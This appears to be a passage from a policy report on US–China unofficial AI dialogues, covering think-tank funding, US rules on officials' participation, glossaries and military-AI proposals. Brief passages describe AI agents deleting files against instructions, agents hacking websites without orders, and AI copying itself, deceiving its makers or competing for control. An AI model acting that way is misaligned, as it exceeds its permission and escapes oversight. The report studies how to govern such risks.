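The specific proposals were a better guide. Xiao and Cai both wanted a way to communicate about AI incidents, and in September Beijing agreed to an incident channel. An American who took their proposals seriously in May would have been right about what Beijing could accept. This doesn't show that either scholar influenced the decision. The Fudan researchers attributed a similar proposal to Brookings, and they cited a Reuters report that Trump's team already wanted a communication channel. Sun's idea of extending the nuclear commitment to other countries, however, did not appear in the September agreements.

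CICIR may have been even closer to official thinking. Its authors wrote in an essay of 13 May that the two countries needed to build "constructive strategic stability" on AI. Two days later, Caixin's *U.S.-China Summit Signals Shift From Pure Competition* (2026) described the same phrase as a "newly minted" framework from the summit. The CICIR authors may have seen the official language early, helped to write it, or picked up a phrase already circulating in Beijing.

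### Steering and how to guard against it

An American can interpret each speaker correctly and still come home with a distorted picture, because the hosts chose the speakers. Rolland describes how authoritarian hosts leave out sensitive topics, invite friendly experts and ignore critical ones. At a conference China co-sponsored in Myanmar in January 2020, Party officials had more opportunities to speak than scholars did. Beijing also pays for study visits by young think tank staff, who see a modern, efficient China throughout their stay.

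Rolland thinks such methods work best where few people have independent expertise on China, so they are probably less effective on the specialists who attend most US–China dialogues. But a specialist in AI safety may know little about Chinese politics. Sponsors also need checking. In 2020, Tung Chee-hwa headed CUSEF, the Hong Kong foundation that supported the Beijing dialogue on nuclear stability and AI, and was also vice-chairman of an official advisory body linked to the Party's United Front system. Rolland concedes that it is rarely possible to prove a sponsor's money changed what a think tank wrote.

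She considers meetings with authoritarian think tanks legitimate, and potentially fruitful, if the visitors are cautious and know whom they are dealing with. For an AI dialogue, the first safeguard is to find out each delegate's affiliation, past posts and official advisory roles. Mokry classed CICIR as close to the state and Cai as distant from it, so an American might give more weight to CICIR on what Beijing will accept and to Cai on what else it might consider. These labels are only a start, since Mokry left out personal relationships, which outsiders can't observe. She also advises foreigners to watch funding calls and leaders' speeches for signs of what Beijing wants advice on. When demand for advice is high, a scholar from an institute distant from the state may matter more than her position suggests.

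Comparing several institutes also helps, but agreement between them can mislead. In the worked example, agreement from a second scholar who also needed permission would raise the estimate from 57 to 73 per cent if the two spoke independently, but would add nothing if both were following the same guidance. Delegates can look for differences in the reasons and details that scholars give, and read what the same scholars publish in Chinese.

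The most demanding safeguard is to compare private remarks with later official texts. After each round, a delegation can write down what every Chinese participant said Beijing would accept or refuse, then check those notes against the next communiqué or regulation. The Chatham House Rule allows this if the names stay among people who were in the room. The delegation has to count the wrong predictions as well as the correct ones, or every scholar will look well informed. After several rounds, it can replace the invented percentages with rough estimates of its own.

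## How American think tanks depend on government and funders

Chinese delegates have reason to run similar checks on the American delegates, many of whom used to work in government and may do so again. According to the Hoover Institution chapter, the United States had about 1,800 think tanks, roughly half of them inside universities. Most of the others are private charities that compete for donations. The US government's influence over them comes through jobs, contracts and access to officials, because it doesn't own them or appoint their directors.

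### Careers in and out of government

New presidents replace much of the senior staff in Washington, and many senior officials work at think tanks before or after serving in government. Sarah Beran served on Biden's National Security Council before the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations chose her as its president. Ryan Hass worked on China for the same council under Barack Obama, then moved to Brookings. Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, and by January 2025 he was leading the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

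Republicans move the same way. Elbridge Colby, who holds Kahl's old post under Trump, previously co-founded the Marathon Initiative, a think tank on great power competition, according to his official biography, the Department of War's *Elbridge A. Colby*. (Trump gave the Defense Department its new name in September 2025.)

The Americans are worth meeting largely because of these careers. According to the Hoover Institution interviews, Fu Ying, the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre, told participants in one joint project that she hoped some of them would enter government, because otherwise it would not have been worth much. The interviews also describe how, in the weeks after Trump's first election, Fu hurried to see an American analyst with ties to the incoming team, and a string of embassy officials followed. They lost interest once it became clear that the analyst wasn't getting a job.

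An American scholar who hopes to serve in the next administration has a reason not to embarrass the politicians who would appoint her. But she can attack the current government and still have a career, because the party in power doesn't control appointments after the other party takes office. A Chinese scholar doesn't have that alternative, because there is only one party to please.

### Who pays

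Federally funded research and development centres, one type of American institute, depend entirely on government money. Some other think tanks do contract research for federal agencies, and the public never sees most of it. Three of the think tanks in the Hoover Institution interviews took no money from any government and relied on an endowment or on private and foundation gifts. Funders often help choose the subject, but by convention they don't dictate the findings, and a think tank should turn down money from a funder who tries. Some institutes have broken this convention, according to the chapter.

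One scholar asked CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation, to support a book on US–China relations. CUSEF wanted half the contributors to be Chinese and asked for the right to review the manuscript before publication, so the scholar refused and looked elsewhere. Analysts involved in two other books that CUSEF funded said its chairman had been "hands-off". Most interviewees let Chinese funders pay for travel and meetings in Beijing, while a few refused on principle or because of regulations. These accounts date from 2018, and American institutes may have become more careful since.

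The public can learn the names of some sponsors of AI dialogues, such as Minderoo for the Brookings–Tsinghua series and CUSEF for the Beijing talks on nuclear stability, but seldom how much they gave or on what conditions. The source of funding for the 2023 talks between AI companies and Chinese experts doesn't appear to be public. American tax law requires most charities to report their large donors to the tax authorities but not to the public, so public disclosure is largely voluntary. The Hoover chapter recommended that think tanks publish the source of funding for their events and publications.

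Technology companies have a commercial stake in what the two governments agree. The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists Tarun Chhabra on a panel about China as both a visiting fellow at Hoover and head of national security at Anthropic, so the audience can take his company tie into account. A company's gift to a think tank's general budget is much harder to connect with what a delegate later says about chip controls or model testing.

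### The Logan Act and Congress

Congress passed the Logan Act after George Logan, an opposition politician, went to France on his own to reduce its tensions with the United States. The law sets a maximum sentence of three years in prison for unauthorised diplomacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015). In more than two centuries, prosecutors have brought two indictments and won no convictions. The first, in 1803, was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied to France. The second, in 1853, was against a man who had written to the president of Mexico. *The Logan Act* (2018), also from the Congressional Research Service, describes both cases.

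As written, the Act could apply to some Track 2 delegates. It covers dealings with any "officer or agent" of a foreign government, which might well include a researcher at an institute run by a Chinese ministry. A prosecutor would still have to prove the American delegate's intent.

A court might strike down the Logan Act if someone were tried under it. In 1964 a federal court called two of its key terms "vague and indefinite", and a ban on speech about diplomacy would have to pass the strictest test under the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting foreign terrorist organisations, even though the ban restricted speech. Congress and the executive had backed that ban with detailed findings, but the Logan Act has none.

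Officials discussed the Logan Act in 2017 over the conduct of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser. *Logan Act Nonenforcement* (2018), a law review article, concludes that charging him under it was never realistic. It dates the last indictment to 1852, a year earlier than the research service does. The State Department has occasionally enforced the Act's prohibitions by suspending passports or restricting travel. A Track 2 delegate is more likely to face these measures than prison, though even they are unlikely.

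Congress can disrupt a think tank's event through publicity alone. In 2018, Senator Rubio challenged the American host of an event with Wang Huiyao over Wang's ties to the United Front system. The host had already planned to mention those ties at the event, according to the Hoover Institution, but a magazine article about Rubio's letter left that out, and Wang withdrew. He later spoke at another American think tank, which didn't note the affiliation, and no member of Congress seems to have noticed. One interviewee complained that Washington expected people to be "for or against" China. This single episode from eight years ago illustrates how such pressure works, but it can't establish how common the pressure is today.

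### The Pentagon's suspension

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference in Colorado. It then suspended participation in all think tank events "until further notice", according to Fox News. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would vet every event to avoid lending its name to organisations that "run counter to the values of this administration" (Bertuca, 2025, *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events*). The order required civil servants, military officers and senior leaders to submit talking points before speaking, The Hill reported in *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*. In early August, The Washington Times (2025) found that some think tanks were still advertising events with senior officers, including one at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with a vice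 admiral.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the suspension with case-by-case approval on 15 September. His memo, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), lets the department refuse organisations that haven't shown "professionalism". It also says that officials need not engage only with institutions that share the department's views. The rules cover every event that the US government doesn't organise but don't name any banned events, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which relays a Politico report. They favour events with "broad audiences", which puts small, closed meetings at a disadvantage when inviting officers.

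The total ban had ended by March 2026, when Colby spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the transcript, *A Conversation With Elbridge Colby*, he addressed a full room and about 400 people online. The approval rules probably still apply. The Aspen Security Forum agenda for July 2026 listed Trump's trade representative and the chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, but no serving Pentagon leader. The agenda doesn't show whether the department refused or the organisers didn't ask.

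Days before Colby's talk, Hegseth had cancelled the fellowships that placed officers at the council. His memo, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (Department of War, 2026), ended 93 fellowships at 22 institutions, starting in the 2026–27 academic year. Fifteen of the fellowships were at seven think tanks, including Brookings, CSIS and New America, whose experts take part in Track 2 talks with China. The criteria for replacement partners include "minimal relationships with adversaries" and "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Hegseth didn't mention Track 2, but if his staff read the first criterion literally, regular talks with a Chinese university could count against a think tank.

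Researchers told the news site NOTUS that the cuts would separate the military from institutions working on AI. The Takshashila Institution's *The Pentagon's Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance*, an Indian analysis of the 2025 ban, argues that the administration is shifting influence among think tanks according to loyalty. The list of new partners fits this argument fairly well, since it includes conservative colleges such as Hillsdale and Liberty. Colby's talk fits it less well, and personal ties evidently still provide some access. The council's president introduced him as a longtime member and mentioned his friendship with Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in Biden's White House.

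These rules don't stop Track 2 meetings, but they make Track 1.5 meetings harder. They don't obviously cover private Pentagon briefings like the one American delegates received before the 2024 talks on military AI in Thailand, though a cautious official might now decline to give one.

### What each government can control

| Means of control | Chinese authorities | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the head of a think tank | Usual at state institutes | No power over private ones |
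| Approving delegates and topics | Often required before a meeting | Not required for private citizens |
| Travel | Can refuse permission or hold passports | Can refuse visas to Chinese guests; has rarely restricted Americans |
| Money | Funds most institutes | Can end its own grants and contracts |
| Access to officials | Can withdraw it | Can withdraw it |
| Penalties for opinions | Can include dismissal or detention | Loss of access, contracts or a future post |

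The two governments are most alike in their control over access, since officials in either country can stop returning an expert's calls without explanation. Their control over funding differs in degree. The Pentagon paid for research connected with the nuclear dialogue and could stop, but an American institute can then ask a foundation for money. The systems differ in kind on approval, because Beijing vets what scholars say, while the nearest American parallel, the order to submit talking points, applies to the Pentagon's own staff.

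Still, a government that chooses partners partly by how little they criticise it is penalising opinions. An institute that wants its military fellows back has a reason to criticise the government less, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

### Whether the Trump administration engages less

Some Track 2 participants told NPR in September 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged than earlier ones, which made their work harder. Scott Kennedy of CSIS also told NPR that the moment called for leadership and "what we're seeing is a vacuum". NPR gave no count of briefings or meetings to support the comparison. Several of the best-known American participants served Democratic presidents, so they may be describing their own loss of access as much as a change of policy.

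News reports of the Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 named no serving American official, and the Pentagon's rules discourage its staff from attending such meetings.

The best counterexample is Bessent's speech in November at the gala dinner of the National Committee, an organiser of Track 2 talks. The Treasury livestreamed it, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A Treasury secretary who thought such organisations disloyal would hardly have spoken there. But the speech doesn't show that he listens to the committee's delegates, and Bessent also said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between the two countries. The participants are probably right about the drop in engagement, at least up to September, but it varies by department. The Treasury, which now leads the AI talks, has been friendlier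 in public than the Pentagon.

### The organisers' interest in dialogue

People who run dialogues get grants, travel and standing from them, so they have a reason to call the dialogues useful whatever the results. They also depend on Beijing for visas. "Access to China is my livelihood," a scholar who also works as a consultant told the Hoover Institution interviewers. Two others had heard from visa agents that their think tanks were on a Chinese blacklist.

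The objection is a good reason to discount organisers' praise, but their interests do not always determine what they do. Several of the Hoover interviewees had the same interests and still cut back their work with China. One institution had ended joint projects with China and was instead helping other countries deal with it. Critics of dialogue also have interests. One scholar said his board had become tougher on China, and a think tank can raise money by raising alarm about China as well as by promoting cooperation.

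An organiser's testimony is most credible when it goes against his interest. Kennedy, for example, told NPR that Track 2 talks are "not going to solve the giant problems on their own". A claim that a dialogue changed policy serves the organiser's interest, so it needs support from a dated document or an official with nothing to gain.

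## The unofficial dialogues on AI and what they produced

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced dated documents, so outsiders can compare its organisers' accounts with what the delegates wrote. The series grew out of a forum in Beijing in July 2019. CISS, the Tsinghua centre, held a session there on governing AI, and Brookings then asked its chair, Fu Ying, about a regular dialogue on AI and national security, as Xiao Qian of CISS recalled at the Brookings webinar of January 2025.

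Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, said on the same occasion that AI had been improving fast and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, but the two governments hardly discussed the subject. He worried that each might build up its military AI because the other was doing so, until they ended up in a conflict neither wanted. He thought a bilateral dialogue was the place to begin because he believed norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between two superpowers and then reached other countries.

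John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the project with Fu. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, Andrew Forrest's Australian charity, supported it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
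|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | October 2019, Beijing; February 2020, Munich; October 2020, online | Off-limits targets and data, human oversight, norms |
| 4–6 | April 2021, October 2021 and April 2022, all online | In round 6: definitions, hypothetical cases, testing |
| 7 | 2022 or 2023 | Founding of a working group on terms |
| 8 | September 2023, Milan | Terms, drone swarms, language models |
| 9 | February 2024, Munich | The first six glossary terms |
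| 10 | June 2024, Bali | Terms, a crisis simulation, the official talks |
| 11 | October 2024, Venice | Catastrophic risk, disinformation |
| 12 | February 2025, Munich | Risk terms, AI in command systems |
| 13 | November 2025, Dubai | Levels of risk, non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control, misuse, nuclear and biological security |

The pandemic kept the teams online for four consecutive rounds. Allen and Fu still chaired the last of these, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022). By the Milan round, Colin Kahl, formerly of the Pentagon, was speaking for the Americans. Ryan Hass, who runs the project at Brookings, said on the Brookings podcast in 2026 that some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing, while others had made sudden progress.

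The teams were larger and more varied than their leaders' names suggest, and most rounds had 30 to 40 people. In April 2024 the Chinese side named 17 members in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). They included two retired senior colonels, a military lawyer, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, and Liu Chong of CICIR, an institute most outsiders link to the Ministry of State Security. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

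Some participants worked for government institutions. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead in 2022, worked at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. An American who moderated a session in Bali worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University. Such researchers don't make policy, but their government employment brought some rounds closer to Track 1.5 than the organisers' label implies.

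The American AI company Anthropic also took part. Michael Sellitto, its head of geopolitics, moderated a session in Milan and chaired one in Munich in 2025. In Bali he gave a talk on the future of AI companies in the two countries. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his Chinese counterpart for that session was Lu Chuanying, a scholar from a Shanghai think tank. None of the 17 named members of the Chinese team worked for an AI developer. The Americans could therefore hear what Chinese strategists thought of AI, but they probably learned less about how Chinese companies test it.

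### Memos and invented crises

Before the first rounds, each team sent the other short memos on how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful were about the ways AI fails. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't know how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to deploy them early and without safeguards, which gives the planners a reason to do the same. A memo showing that the Chinese experts know about the failures weakens that reason, but only if China's military knows about them too.

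The delegations also worked through hypothetical crises, many of them written by Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She began with simple cases to get delegates away from their prepared positions, and found that they were willing to discuss even the use of nuclear weapons this way. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At later in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

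Sometimes the Chinese side wrote the scenario. Schneider said the two sides' different choices showed what each feared most, but she gave no examples. Lu, who played in the games, remembered that almost everyone wanted to keep a human involved and that nobody wanted events to get out of hand. People would likely say this in front of colleagues from the other side, so it is weak evidence of what either military would do under attack.

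The Chinese team prepared between rounds. In September 2021, a month before the fifth round, it discussed terms and scenarios with experts from two military universities and a state-owned defence electronics group, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security* (2021). Xiao said that more than 20 Chinese experts had contributed to the project, many of whom did not attend every round. The dialogue therefore gave China's specialists on military AI a reason to meet each other.

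### What the teams agreed in 2020 and 2024

The delegates published nothing for the first 14 months. In December 2020 the two chairs published a pair of essays, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Allen listed the questions the teams had discussed: whether some targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI, whether there should be "AI-free zones", whether some data should be off limits for training such weapons, and whether countries could agree not to corrupt each other's training data. An attacker who corrupted that data might cause a system to treat civilian targets as military ones.

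The essays contain no agreed answers to these questions. The two teams affirmed only that such weapons should comply with international law, that they should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. They shared some worries, including that AI might act so fast that a conflict would escalate before anyone could stop it. They wanted more testing, and more research into systems whose decisions people can understand.

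Fu was sceptical about a complete ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. She thought countries would take too long to agree on one and that the military use of AI was "all but inevitable". Her team proposed grading weapons on five levels of automation, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Negotiators could then set different rules for different levels. The scale is not among the three points both teams affirmed.

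In April 2024, a month before the Geneva meeting, the American organisers added an important item to the list in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They reported that both teams believed humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also repeated the earlier points on human oversight and on international law, in particular distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an army to attack only military targets, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians.

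The point about law requires little of either country, since both already accept these principles, but it rules out the argument that a machine's decisions fall outside them. The point about oversight is weaker than it sounds because "appropriate" can mean approving every shot or only approving the weapon's design. The nuclear point is the most definite of the three because it specifies one decision and who must make it, although it still allows AI to shape the warnings and advice that a president sees beforehand. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima seven months later, but that does not show that the dialogue influenced them.

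### Why there are two glossaries

At the seventh round, the teams set up a working group on terminology. According to the Chinese interim report, Tsinghua's experts had proposed 64 terms and Brookings' experts 42 by February 2023, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation". That phrase probably overstates how much they had agreed. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) reports that in September 2023 the group was still discussing how to interpret 25 overlapping entries and planned to release a joint glossary. The 25 terms seem to have been the ones on both lists.

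In August 2024 each side published its own glossary instead of a joint one, and both have since added terms for the risks of advanced AI. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the Americans' view that parallel texts help each side understand precisely what the other means. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher in the working group, told the webinar that the experts learned more from asking why their definitions differed than they would have from agreeing on shared definitions.

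This is a good argument, but the earlier plan suggests that the experts also settled for what they could get. Xiao had taken encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. In 2025, Forrest still incorrectly called the result a "common glossary".

Neither text is official. The Americans took most of their definitions from US government documents. The Chinese experts drew on a military dictionary, technical standards and a paper their government submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. Their entry on those weapons, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), differs from the American one in purpose as well as wording.

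| | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| What is an autonomous weapon? | One that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | No single test; it depends on how much autonomy a weapon has and at which steps of an attack |
| Does it count if a human can override it? | Yes | Yes, as an "acceptable" weapon, if humans can intervene at any time |
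| What should governments prohibit? | The definition proposes no ban | "Unacceptable" weapons: lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways nobody can predict |

A drone can circle over a battlefield, look for enemy radars and dive onto one when it finds it, while its operator remains able to call it back. Such a drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It is acceptable under the Chinese one, provided that it also complies with the law of war. If the enemy jams its radio, the operator can no longer intervene, so the drone fails the Chinese test for acceptable weapons. But it still attacks only radars, so it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't meet the full test for unacceptable weapons either, which leaves it unclassified if the Chinese scheme is read literally.

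If the two governments signed a promise not to use "autonomous weapons", the Americans would have to give up the drone and perhaps some human-supervised missile defences. The Chinese could say they had given up only the kind they call "unacceptable". Hardly any weapon has all five features that define that kind, and an army could exempt one that did by adding an off switch. Indiscriminate weapons are also already illegal. Negotiators would do better to avoid the term and specify what a weapon must do in particular situations, such as when it loses contact with its operator.

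Kania (2020), in a Brookings paper on Chinese military technology, found that Chinese strategists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than autonomous ones. She thought this might reflect an interest in how intelligently a weapon selects its targets. Adopting those terms wouldn't solve the problem, because a gun that fires at anything its radar detects could be autonomous without using AI, and a missile with an AI camera could still need a person to approve every launch.

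The glossaries also show that the Chinese experts are sometimes the stricter side. The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners against autonomous weapons often use, isn't an official military term in China, but they explain it as human confirmation at the critical points of a mission, including before a strike. The American definition requires informed operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a properly tested weapon, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to confirm each strike.

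The term "loss of control" may matter more to the official talks. The American glossary describes a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese entry, which the legal scholar Li Qiang wrote for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is broader because it also covers any system that fails to pursue the goals people intended. Li also includes terrorists who learn from an AI model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

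If an AI agent ignores an instruction and deletes a company's files before an engineer shuts it down, it has therefore gone out of control by the Chinese definition but probably not by the American one. Americans would classify the terrorist's use of a model as misuse. If officials used these definitions for the incident channel, Beijing might expect a warning about events that Washington didn't think it had to report.

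Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and helps plan its operations, and "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. The choice of test could decide whether a government is responsible for what an AI agent did without orders.

Even when the two sides agree on a term, its meaning could surprise outsiders. The Americans define an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Researchers normally use the term only for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

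### Papers on military AI

After the glossaries, members of the two teams started to write about policy together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson sets out a model of how AI could cause a military crisis, and Kahl, Xiao and Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao each respond separately. In the model, the crisis begins with a technical failure or a government's decision. The AI system then acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems of its own that could also fail.

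Governments can't regulate every possible cause at once, so Sisson looks for a way to rank them. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities. Suppose one kind of failure would kill 1,000 people and has a yearly chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Another would kill 10 people and has a chance of 1 in 100. The expected deaths are between 0.01 and 1 a year for the first and 0.1 for the second, so either could deserve priority. (The numbers are invented.)

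As alternatives, Sisson suggests counting the foreseeable ways each type of system could cause a crisis, or starting with the systems closest to deployment. Sun finds the second the most practical, but he warns that a technology that looks immature may suddenly come into use, so he would also monitor new systems. He adds that in many systems that supposedly have a human in charge, the person only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, a problem the agreed phrases about human oversight leave out.

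Kahl's list of measures is the most specific text to come out of the dialogue. Among other things, he suggests that the two countries:

- tell each other in advance about exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons afterwards;
- exchange documents on how they test military AI, but not the code;
- require a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a patrol plane;
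- promise not to fake or manipulate messages on official channels with AI;
- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

Sun also favours advance notice, in his case of deployments, and reports after operations. Otherwise he and Xiao respond to Sisson's model, not Kahl's list, so the paper doesn't show that the Chinese side would accept the list. Much of Xiao's reply is about American policy. She describes a "security dilemma", in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and cites American export controls as an example.

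Members of both teams also wrote the Brookings paper *AI risks from non-state actors*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the paper as part of the progress that unofficial talks made in 2026. Non-state actors are a suitable subject for a joint paper because neither team has to defend its own country's armed forces.

### Scientists and the other series

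Four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the list of participants on the dialogues' website, also includes Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who spoke at the Brookings–Tsinghua dinner in Munich in 2025. The scientists' group therefore shares some Chinese members with the strategists' group.

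The scientists' best-known statement, from their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposes five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice that September, participants called for countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that others could verify.

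These limits cover what an AI system may do, whoever owns it, and are more precise than anything the strategists have agreed about weapons. But they still need thresholds. For example, OpenAI's agents have since hacked into websites without orders, and whether that crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as serious.

Less is on record about other dialogue series. CSIS, the Washington think tank, runs a wide-ranging economic dialogue that includes AI. Scott Kennedy, a participant, told NPR, as KPBS reported, that such talks give policymakers "a sort of road map" of the other side's views and likely reactions. He didn't mention any agreed proposals on AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations did publish agreed proposals on AI after its digital economy dialogue in October 2025. DefenseScoop covered talks on military AI in Thailand in May 2024. These took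 place between two Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, so they were evidently a separate meeting.

### Where agreement stops

Scientists find it easiest to agree about dangerous behaviour in AI systems, because they can describe it without accusing either country. Former officers can agree on procedures, such as how to test a weapon or investigate an accident, since both militaries want equipment that works. Policy scholars cover the most subjects, but they also have to deal with the disputes between their governments.

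Export controls are the hardest of these disputes to keep out of the dialogues. Xiao told the webinar that each new round of American sanctions made the dialogue more difficult. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the official talks should compare technical practices and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This would let engineers get on with their work. But Chinese experts such as Xiao regard the controls as a main cause of the mistrust, and they may see a safety agenda that omits them as a way for Washington to get what it wants without conceding anything.

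Verification is as much a technical problem as a political one. Kahl notes that an inspector can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. An inspector who looked closely enough to be sure would also learn things useful to a spy or an attacker. Lu drew a related lesson from cybersecurity, where governments agreed on norms and then accused each other of breaking them because nobody could prove who had done what. He was more hopeful about AI safety, since the problems are more technical and no country wants a system it can't control. His optimism seems better founded for accidents than for weapons, which governments have reasons to hide.

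The delegates have made the least visible progress on the details of military AI. When a journalist at the 2025 webinar asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, nobody volunteered at first. Schneider then answered for the American side. She said that the US had published its policies while the dialogue was "still waiting" for similar public statements from China, and none of the Chinese panellists replied.

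Early rounds concentrated on weapons, but in Venice the delegates turned to catastrophic risk and disinformation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By February 2026 they were discussing how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). Better AI explains part of this change in agenda, but the new subjects are also easier to agree on. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions from 2019 to 2024 "progressed haltingly", and that consensus may be more feasible on social questions than on military security.

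The delegates still discuss military subjects. In Dubai they discussed AI and nuclear weapons, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). But after nearly seven years of dialogue on military subjects, Sun advised the two countries, in his essay for the 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues, to build on the principles they already share instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He would leave the details to experts and retired officers for now.

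### What participants hear from the Chinese side

Several Americans say that their Chinese counterparts have become more worried about AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told NPR in September 2026 that China sees itself as the underdog in AI. He said the Chinese had begun to admit that they are behind in some areas but consider the subject, in his paraphrase, "too important not to have these dialogues". R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that he thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could follow. He had also heard Chinese concern about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

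This account comes from people who want the talks to continue, and nobody else can check the remarks they describe. NPR also reported that when American AI companies called that same week for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, the idea was poorly received in China, which is a reason for caution. The Chinese side was also still more concerned than the American one about political stability and making its own chips.

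Published texts partly support the claim. At the January 2025 webinar, Hass said the Chinese team had been more doubtful than his own that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) would arrive soon or at all. Lu agreed that current methods wouldn't lead to it, though Xiao said experts in China were divided. In a September 2026 essay for Foreign Policy, Xiao wrote that the two countries were converging on the importance of AI safety. She noted that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu had begun to speak publicly about general intelligence and the need for safety assessments.

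The Chinese glossary provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. At the end of 2025, Li found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing, so he turned to China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that AI might one day copy itself, gather resources and compete with humanity for control. Chinese delegates who raise that danger with Americans are now repeating a published Chinese position, so their concern takes less daring to express but is more likely to reflect what officials think.

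## How unofficial ideas reached governments in nuclear and military talks

Delegates can learn from each other for years without either government changing what it does. Transfer happens when an idea, a text or a contact passes from an unofficial meeting into official policy or talks. The evidence needed to show transfer depends on the route, but it must be more than a resemblance between what experts proposed and what governments later did, because officials may have had the idea first or even given it to the delegates.

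| Route | What passes | Evidence that would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who take office | Knowledge and contacts | A decision in office that draws on the meetings |
| Debriefs | What the other side said | A dated report, and an official who changed a plan after reading it |
| Published texts | A proposal or a form of words | Distinctive wording in a later official document, with no earlier official source |
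| Ideas floated for officials | The other side's reaction | An official who describes what she floated, what she heard back and what she did next |
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions | Negotiators who use the definitions or build on them |

The AI dialogues are too recent and too private to show whether most of these routes work. American and Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons for much longer, and participants from both sides have written about the results.

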